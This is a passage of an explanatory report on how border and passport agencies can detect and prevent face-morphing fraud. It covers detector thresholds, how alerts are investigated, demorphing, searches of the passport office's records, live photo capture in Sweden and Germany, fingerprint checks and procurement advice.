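Ngan and Grother advise agencies to choose a threshold according to the risk of fraud and the staff available to investigate. A passport office might set its threshold based on how many cases its reviewers can handle in a day. German authorities issue about 14 million identity documents a year, so checking every application with a 1% false detection rate would produce 140,000 false alerts annually. An online enrolment service can use a lower threshold because it can ask anyone it flags to come to an office, provided there is one nearby.

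At a busy gate where fraud is rare, they suggest a high threshold. They also suggest loosening the face matcher to keep queues down, which brings risks, and skipping morph detection for passports from countries where staff photograph the applicant. If half the travellers held such passports, false alerts would halve. But the gate would have to check each passport's issue date, because a country that takes photos live today may have accepted applicants' own pictures a few years ago.

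Ngan also suggested running detection "behind the scenes", Biometric Update reported from the May 2026 workshop. Travellers pass through the gate as usual, and investigators look at the flagged cases later. False alerts delay nobody, and the agency learns how the detector performs with its own cameras. But a person with a morphed photo will already have crossed the border by the time anyone looks.

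Such a pilot could also give a first real estimate of how common morphs are, but only if staff investigate the alerts rather than just count them. With about 1,000 false alerts expected, the total would typically vary by about 32 in either direction by chance, enough to hide seven alerts for real morphs.

### Investigating an alert

Having an officer compare the two faces again may not settle whether the photo is morphed. *The Morphing Attack* (EINSTEIN Consortium, 2026) reports that when people compared a suspect photo with a live one, border guards were right 64.7% of the time on average and face comparison experts 72.6%. If the guards made errors equally often on morphs and normal photos, they would wrongly confirm about 350 of every 1,000 false alerts.

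Ngan and Grother therefore recommend that after an alert at the gate, an officer take the traveller aside, look for scars, moles or ear shapes that differ between the passport photo and the person, and take a new, high-quality picture. Software should then compare the passport photo with both the gate picture and the new picture, and compare those two pictures with each other.

For an honest traveller, the score should rise from each comparison to the next. The gate picture may be poor, the new picture is better, and two pictures from the same day should match best. If the passport photo scores unusually low against the new picture, and the passport is only a few years old, the photo may be a morph. With an older passport, ageing could explain the low score, and so could an injury or surgery.

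If an applicant submits a digital photo, the passport office can check its metadata, which may name the editing program or give a date or place that contradicts the application. A careful attacker would remove this data. The office can also reject the photo and ask the applicant to come in for a new one, which is usually simpler than proving that the first was a morph.

### What printing and scanning do to detectors

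Many passport offices receive photos on paper and scan them. Earlier tests found that this barely reduces a good morph's chance of matching both people. But it can ruin single-image detection, because printing and scanning blur the traces the detector relies on and add new patterns.

In NIST's 2020 test, most detectors missed few scanned morphs, but only because they classified nearly every scanned photo as a morph. The University of Bologna's detector had done well on digital morphs made with the university's own methods, but its miss rate rose by 49% when NIST printed and scanned the same morphs.

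Neurotechnology's results may reflect the same difficulty. Its detector missed 35.3% of the visa-like morphs at the 1% setting and 76.3% of a printed and scanned subset, but at the 10% setting it missed fewer of the scanned ones. This is probably because scanning raised the scores of some normal photos, so the detector needed a much higher threshold to keep false detections to 1%.

Printing and scanning still cause problems for morph detectors. *Printed and Scanned* (October 2026) tested eight single-image detectors, old and new, on printed and scanned versions of an existing photo collection that none of them had trained on. The effect depended strongly on which of six methods had made the morphs, so an agency can't correct for scanning with one fixed adjustment.

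Image resolution also affects how detectors perform. In the 2020 test, some detectors made fewer errors on larger images, but at a fixed threshold, higher resolution led to fewer false detections and more missed morphs. An office that sets its threshold using large digital files and then receives small ones will get more false detections than it expected.

### Recovering the hidden face

Demorphing tries to undo the blend. In a simple landmark morph, each pixel is a weighted average of two aligned photos. If the gate's picture shows one of the two people, software can in principle subtract that person's share and recover the other:

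hidden face = (passport photo − α × live photo) / (1 − α)

Here α is the live person's share of the morph. If a point has a brightness of 160 in the passport photo and 140 in the live one, and α = 0.5, the hidden face has a brightness of (160 − 0.5 × 140) / 0.5 = 180 there. Subtracting the traveller's live photo from a genuine passport photo in this way leaves roughly the same face. If the passport photo is a morph, a different face should appear, and a face matcher can confirm that it doesn't match the person at the gate.

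α is unknown at the gate, and the picture taken there is not the one the attacker blended, so differences in light and pose end up in the recovered face. Newer methods use neural networks instead of direct subtraction. Raul Ismayilov of the University of Twente presented one, SFDemorpher, at the May 2026 workshop. His team built it with both synthetic and real photos. NIST has added a demorphing track to its evaluation to test how well software recovers the original faces.

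A recovered face could help investigators more than a score. At a border, the face would resemble the passport's owner, who is already named in the document. At a passport office that has an older, trusted photo of the applicant, it would resemble the unknown person who plans to travel.

### Searching the passport office's records

Many passport offices already search a database of earlier photos to catch people applying under two names. Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka (2022), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 4A*, tested whether the same search could reveal morphs, using eight search algorithms and a database of 1.6 million people.

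The method looks at the two highest scores from the search. Someone who renews with a genuine photo should match their own earlier photos very strongly. A morph should match them too, but less strongly, because half the face belongs to somebody else. If the other person is also in the database, their photo may appear near the top of the list with a similar score. The team trained a small neural network to recognise these patterns of scores. These are the shares of morphs that the best versions caught in renewals:

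| Earlier photos in the database | Caught at 1% false detections | Caught at 0.1% false detections |
|---|---|---|
| Several of the applicant | 98% | 83% |
| One of the applicant and one of the other person | 92% | 74% |
| One of the applicant only | 77% | 65% |

Ngan and colleagues note that at 0.1% these results were better than those of many differential detectors in NIST's main test. For a renewal, an existing search system is therefore a serious alternative to buying a separate detector.

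The method fails for first applications. Without an earlier photo of the applicant, the best version caught 0.2% of morphs at a false detection rate of 0.1%. Nothing in the database shows what the applicant's score should be, so a morph looks much like any other new face.

The test also made the method look better than it is, because every morph was an equal blend made with a single tool. A morph with only 30% of the other person would lower the applicant's score less and be harder to notice. The method depends on the earlier photos being genuine. If the applicant's last passport already contained a morph of the same two people, a new morph would match it very well.

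The third row is probably closest to the Slovenian cases, because the Albanian travellers had no particular reason to be in Slovenia's passport records. Ngan and Grother suggest combining the search with S-MAD and with D-MAD against each of the applicant's earlier photos, then calling the applicant in if the results agree.

### Taking the photo at the passport office

All these methods try to find a morph that somebody has already submitted. If an official takes the photo in person, the applicant has no file to alter.

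Swedish police have taken passport applicants' photos themselves since 2005. *Live Enrollment for Identity Documents in Europe* (Kalvet, Karlzén and colleagues, 2018) describes the procedure. An officer photographs the applicant at a police office and compares the new photo with earlier ones. The applicant can't have a copy. When the applicant collects the passport, an officer compares the photo on the chip with the person. Norway introduced a very similar system in the same year, although it posts the finished passports. Under the Norwegian immigration directorate's current instructions, UDI's *Photo/passport photo*, the police or a diplomatic mission also photographs every foreigner who applies for a visa, residence permit or travel document.

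Swedish passports took two to four weeks to deliver with paper applications and one week after the reform, according to *Benefits with live enrollment in Sweden* (Österlindh, 2024). Österlindh, an adviser to the Swedish police, also says that live capture has eliminated morphed pictures and lookalikes' photos from applications. The claim about morphs is believable because applicants no longer supply a picture, but Österlindh gives no figures to support it.

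Germany stopped accepting printed photos on 1 May 2025. ICAO's *Deployment of live enrollment of facial images in Germany* (2025), a presentation by the German interior ministry, says that parliament passed the law in 2020 and that photographers' associations won a compromise under which applicants can have their photo taken at the office or by a registered photographer. The photographer logs in with an electronic ID and uploads the encrypted photo to a certified cloud service, and the applicant receives a code that lets the office retrieve it. City of Munich's *Digital passport photos for ID cards and passports* describes the same two options.

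The applicant never handles the file in either case, which removes the easiest way to submit a morph. But a photographer can still alter a picture before uploading it, so Germany's system, unlike Sweden's, depends on the honesty of thousands of private businesses. Fraunhofer IGD's *Digital Passport Photos Offer Better Protection* lists untrustworthy service providers and mistakes by officials among the remaining weaknesses. These concerns are sound, though the institute has an interest in raising them because it develops morph detection software. The German login should at least make a dishonest photographer easier to trace.

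The rollout was complicated because Germany has around 11,000 municipalities with different computer systems. The first camera units arrived late and were not good enough, so the ministry asked the manufacturer to improve them. The ministry expected to have about 9,000 units in place by the end of 2025, and expected well over 90% of offices to offer on-site photos eventually.

Live capture does not stop every fraud. Kalvet and colleagues say that an inattentive clerk might miss make-up, a mask or a photo held in front of the applicant's face. Someone with false birth papers could also get a genuine passport with a genuine photo. Self-service booths are less secure than a staffed desk. Ngan and Grother say that a booth's photos are trustworthy only if the booth can detect presentation attacks, because an applicant could otherwise show the camera a morph on a tablet. The booth should also send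 the photo directly to the authority and protect it cryptographically.

Other countries have been slower to change. Kalvet and colleagues report that in 2016 France, Italy, Spain and the UK had not yet introduced live capture, and Estonia offered it alongside posted and emailed photos. In 2026, Di Domenico and colleagues still described unsupervised photos as common in many countries' passport procedures. ICAO (2025) advises phasing out printed photos, supervising the capture of new photos and avoiding enrolment by mobile phone until it is mature and secure.

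### Fingerprints and the passports already in use

A new rule on passport photos does not affect passports already issued. A ten-year German passport issued in April 2025 with a photo the applicant supplied can be valid until 2035. German gates will also still read passports from countries that continue to accept such photos. Border agencies will therefore need defences against morphs for at least another decade.

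Fingerprints are the best check available where the passport contains them. Officials usually take them in person, so the prints on the chip belong to the applicant even if the photo is a morph, as they did in the Slovenian cases. A wanted person who uses the passport at the gate will have fingerprints that don't match. Ngan and Grother recommend a fingerprint or iris check whenever the passport holds the data, and Ngan has cited Singapore's Changi Airport as an example of checking more than one biometric.

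EU passports have held fingerprints since 2009, so nearly all valid ones should have them. Some travellers still can't be checked by fingerprint. Swedish children under six give no prints, for example, and Sweden issues only a temporary passport to someone whose fingers can't be scanned at all. Many other countries do not put fingerprints on the chip. For their citizens, the gate can check only the face, and differential detection is the main technical safeguard left.

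Live capture will also gradually help expose old morphs. When someone renews a passport, the passport office takes a trustworthy new photo and can compare it with the one on file. Sweden now has several generations of photos for many citizens, and each one makes a substitution easier to notice.

### What agencies can ask of vendors

The German interior ministry has published advice for governments that buy photo systems for passport offices. It prefers a single supplier, chosen by public tender, so that equipment is consistent and easier to connect. That supplier should have to serve small and unprofitable municipalities on the same terms as large ones. The ministry also advises against minimum contract periods and exclusivity clauses, so that offices can ask for new devices at any time.

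This advice concerns cost, service and competition, and covers cameras in passport offices, but it does not specify how well a gate should resist morphs. Ngan and Grother do not set a minimum detection rate either. They expect an agency to choose a detector whose speed and accuracy earlier tests have confirmed, use results from NIST or Bologna as a first estimate, and then test the product in its own operation.

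A useful tender would therefore require the vendor to supply the exact version that NIST tested. It would also set a false detection rate and require the vendor to report how many morphs the product catches at that rate, with separate results for unfamiliar morphing tools, scanned photos and lookalikes.

The agency would also need to test the detector on live pictures from its own gates, with its own face matcher running. secunet says its detector works with its easygate product, and a buyer of a complete gate may find it convenient to get both from one company. But the agency would find it easier to respond to a new kind of morph if its contract let it replace the detector separately, as the German pilot did with face matchers.
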